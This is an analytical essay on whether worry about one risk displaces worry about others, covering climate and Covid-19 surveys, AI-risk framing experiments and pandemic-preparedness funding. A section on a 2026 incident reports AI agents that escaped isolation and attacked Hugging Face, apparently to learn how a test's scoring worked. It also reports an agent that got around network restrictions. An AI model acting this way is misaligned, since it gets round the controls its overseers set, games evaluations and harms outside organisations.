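In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Their earlier poster, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (2020), draws on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It reports that attention to terrorism also fell, and that people who became more worried about Covid-19 also tended to become more worried about climate change.

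Weber is a co-author, and the result is more persuasive because it counts against her own hypothesis. The poster concluded that "worry begets worry", but the published paper is more cautious and reports "limited evidence" for a finite pool of worry.

Attention to climate change fell sharply. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed all the links that people in the United States shared on Facebook. On a typical day before late March 2020, 0.25 per cent of them mentioned climate change, compared with 0.05 per cent over the following months. The share rose during that autumn's wildfires, then fell back. In Britain, Evensen and colleagues found that the share of tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half while their panel's opinions stayed almost the same.

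Spisak and colleagues prefer records of behaviour to surveys, because people may say they care about climate change but do little about it. But sharing an article is also a poor measure of concern. Someone who still worries about the climate may stop posting about it because friends are ill and the subject seems out of place.

A long drop in attention could still reduce worry later. CU Boulder's *Waning attention climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) describes a study in which directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening. Leaf Van Boven, the study's senior author, said that a risk also seems less dangerous to people who are not paying attention to it. Several years of little coverage might therefore weaken concern that had survived a few months of it. Evensen's second survey came too early to detect such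 a decline.

### Recession and war

The hypothesis has more support from studies of recessions than from studies of the pandemic. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews British and American studies in which concern about climate change seemed to fall during economic crises. The pandemic studies it reviews are mixed, with concern falling slightly in Norway and rising in several other European countries. Recessions may have a different effect because people with less money have a reason to play down a problem that is expensive to solve. That would lower concern even if people's capacity for worry were not limited.

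Błaszczyk and Dyczek's own survey covered 2,014 adults in wartime Ukraine in autumn 2023. Respondents rated how much the war had changed their lives on a scale from 0 to 10, and reported how much they worried about suffering bad weather linked to climate change within three years. Just over half rated the war's effect on their lives at 10.

| War's effect on the respondent's life | Share highly worried about the weather |
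|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 44% |
| 6 to 9 | 40% |
| 10 | 56% |

After adjusting for age, sex and place of residence, Błaszczyk and Dyczek estimate that the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great for the worst affected as for the least affected. They suggest that severe experiences make people more alert to other dangers.

There are simpler explanations. Some people give high answers to every question, and an anxious person may feel strongly about both the war and the weather. Błaszczyk and Dyczek have no survey from before the invasion, so they can't tell whether the war changed anyone's mind. Respondents may also have been thinking of environmental damage from the fighting, such as the destruction of the Kakhovka dam that June.

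*Climate Anxiety in Perspective* (Ogunbode, Player and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that found a similar pattern among young British adults. Those who often worried about the climate also worried more often about politics, the economy, Covid-19 and their relationships. But the finite pool of worry hypothesis is that one worry shrinks when another grows. A single survey can't test that because it doesn't track how people's worries change, so the studies that followed people over time deserve more weight.

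### Extinction and AI's present harms

In 2023 an editorial in the journal Nature argued that talk of an AI doomsday was distracting from the damage AI already does. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) by asking why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk from AI makes people worry less about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in the UK. One group read five headlines about existential risk from AI. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

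The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In the final experiment, people in every group thought AI was more likely to cause those harms than to cause a catastrophe.

One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correcting for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. A small effect therefore remains possible. The experiments also can't show the effect of years of alarming coverage, because participants read five short items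 once.

### Missing evidence on pandemics and AI

None of these studies tests whether worry about AI reduces worry about pandemics, so they bear on that question only by analogy. Hoes and Gilardi compared two kinds of AI risk. The Covid-19 studies examined whether worry about a new threat, the pandemic, displaced worry about an older one, whereas AI would now be the new threat. The Ukrainian study is even less directly relevant.

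In their first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also asked how important people thought other social issues were. This question is more relevant here, but the main article does not report the answers. PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* describes an experiment that included both pandemics and unregulated AI. However, each participant read about only one of five categories of risk, so the experiment compared reactions to different risks but did not test whether worry about one reduced worry about another.

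RAND's *U.S. Adults’ Perceptions of Six Possible Global Threats and Hazards* asks Americans about AI, severe pandemics and the other four hazards in RAND's assessment for the 2022 Act. A survey like this can show how the public compares AI and pandemics at one moment. To detect whether worry about one displaces worry about the other, researchers would need to survey the same people again after a major outbreak or AI incident. *The End of the World*, a project description from the Oregon Research Institute, proposes asking about several catastrophes, including very lethal pandemics and AI, and about how much acting on them would detract from work on other global problems.

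The wording of a survey on this question would affect the result. If people must choose the single greatest threat, more can choose AI only if fewer choose something else, even if nobody has become less worried about the other threats. Open-ended questions avoid this problem but record only what comes to mind first. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites surveys in which about 7 per cent of American respondents and 11 per cent of Dutch respondents mentioned AI in their own words. A rise in those figures would show that AI had become more prominent in people's minds, but the same people might be just as worried about disease as before.

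General opinion surveys offer a rough check. According to Security Magazine's *Americans See Spread of Disease as Top International Threat*, 79 per cent of Americans called infectious disease a major threat in March 2020, 27 points more than during the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Concern about China and the world economy had also been rising. A later Pew Research Center survey found that concern about disease had fallen by 7 points since 2022, and that concern about most other threats on its list had also fallen.

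Several of these figures rose together, and most later fell together. If people had a fixed amount of worry, some figures should have risen as others fell. The pattern is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because people could have moved their worry to something Pew did not ask about.

### Panic and neglect

Global health specialists use the phrase "panic and neglect" for a familiar pattern in which politicians spend heavily while an outbreak frightens people, then let preparations decline once it has passed. The United States had done this before Covid-19. After the anthrax letters of 2001, federal grants to prepare hospitals for emergencies rose to about $515 million a year, but by 2020 they had fallen to about $275 million. When the Zika virus spread in 2016, the White House asked Congress for $1.9 billion in February and got $1.1 billion in September. In the meantime, officials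 had to take money from the fight against Ebola.

Congress provided about $4.6 trillion to address Covid-19 and its economic effects, but preparing for the next pandemic attracted much less support. In September 2021 the White House published a plan to spend $65 billion over seven to ten years, and in March 2022 it asked Congress for $88 billion over five. Congress provided neither sum. That March, House leaders also dropped $15.6 billion for the continuing Covid-19 response from a spending bill. In 2023 Congress took back about $27 billion in unspent Covid-19 money as part of a deal on the federal debt limit.

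Congress did pass some lasting measures, including the law that created the White House pandemic office. But parts of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which had supported federal preparedness programmes since 2006, expired in September 2023 while members argued about drug shortages and prices. A large spending agreement in December 2024 included a renewal, but congressional leaders removed the renewal and many other provisions after Donald Trump and Elon Musk attacked the agreement.

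Fading fear of Covid-19 and political division over the government's response to it explain this decline better than worry about AI does. Worry about AI can't have started it, because the largest funding requests had already stalled when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The later renewal failed because of disputes over drug policy and the size of the spending bill.

Unrelated work can displace pandemic work, as it did in Britain when officials moved from preparedness to planning for a no-deal Brexit. The constraint was the number of staff, so the pandemic work could stop without anyone becoming less worried about influenza.

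### The response to the attack on Hugging Face

AI policy also went through a period of alarm in 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in late August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

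The companies reacted first. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, stopped external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

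In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Axios, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council. On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risk, where company representatives and former employees testified. The attack did not cause all of this scrutiny, since a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into the AI companies had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to Axios.

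On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which no court can enforce. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. According to the Associated Press, Trump described the arrangement as a way for the companies to police themselves.

Binding rules changed much less. In early October, the main American laws on advanced models were still two state laws passed before the attack, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules in September, and Amodei was still proposing federal legislation in late November. An EU law that came into force two weeks after the attack postponed duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The European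 Commission had proposed that delay the year before.

Covid-19 and the attack on Hugging Face therefore led to different kinds of action. Congress spent enormous sums in response to Covid-19 because people were dying and businesses were closing. The attack had no comparable effect on the public, and the quickest remedy was for companies to stop some of their own work. A company can order or end a pause in a day. OpenAI began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. On 20 September an agent in training got around its network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI announced a broader pause.

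This cycle was much faster than the cycle of panic and neglect over pandemics, and OpenAI had strengthened some controls between the two incidents. Severe pandemics are usually decades apart, whereas frequent incidents may keep AI on the agenda for longer than a single shock would. Frequent incidents could also get people used to failures that would once have alarmed them.

### Displacement and reinforcement on the agenda

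There is little sign that alarm about AI reduced attention to biosecurity in the second half of 2026. The White House issued its policy on dangerous pathogen research two weeks after the attack and its policy on DNA screening in November. Concern about AI may even have helped biosecurity, since AI company leaders had called for compulsory screening in June, and Britain's package against AI threats included new money for biosecurity.

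However, this support favors some kinds of biosecurity work over others. An official who fears that someone will use AI to design a virus has a strong reason to check DNA orders, but less reason to monitor farm animals for new strains of influenza. If political support for biosecurity came to depend on fear of AI, total funding could rise while the share of effort going to natural outbreaks fell.

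In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the argument that talk of existential risk attracts investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, and turns public discussion and legislation towards future systems, at the expense of people whom AI harms now. They find little evidence that this has happened. Their counterexamples include President Biden's order on AI, which also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses, and California's governor, who in 2024 signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk.

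These examples show that a government can work on both subjects, but not how much time or money one took from the other. The veto could even suggest that concern about present harms had displaced concern about future ones. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For instance, a regulator who requires companies to clean biased training data may do little about the risk of losing control of AI. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they have a stake in the question.

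*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems, though it accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out. The paper argues that the debate over whether to prioritise present or existential harms overlooks much of what AI may do in poorer countries. In pandemic policy, too, governments can agree that a threat is serious and still disagree about whose losses to prioritise.

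Experiments like those of Hoes and Gilardi can't settle whether governments are distracted in this way, because they measure what individuals think, not how institutions set their agendas, distribute funding and direct regulators. The climate studies have the same limit. A member of the public can worry about AI without worrying less about pandemics, but a committee that spends a morning on one can't spend it on the other. Only a small number of people decide how to use that time, and a survey average is weak evidence about them.

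Researchers could study the legislative agenda directly by counting hearings, bills and staff hours before and after an event such as the attack on Hugging Face. In the US, they could compare the two chambers of Congress. The House Energy and Commerce Committee handles both public health preparedness and much of the legislation on AI, while in the Senate different committees lead on the two subjects. If work on pandemics fell only in the House, AI would be a likely cause. A similar fall in both chambers would look more like the neglect that followed earlier outbreaks.
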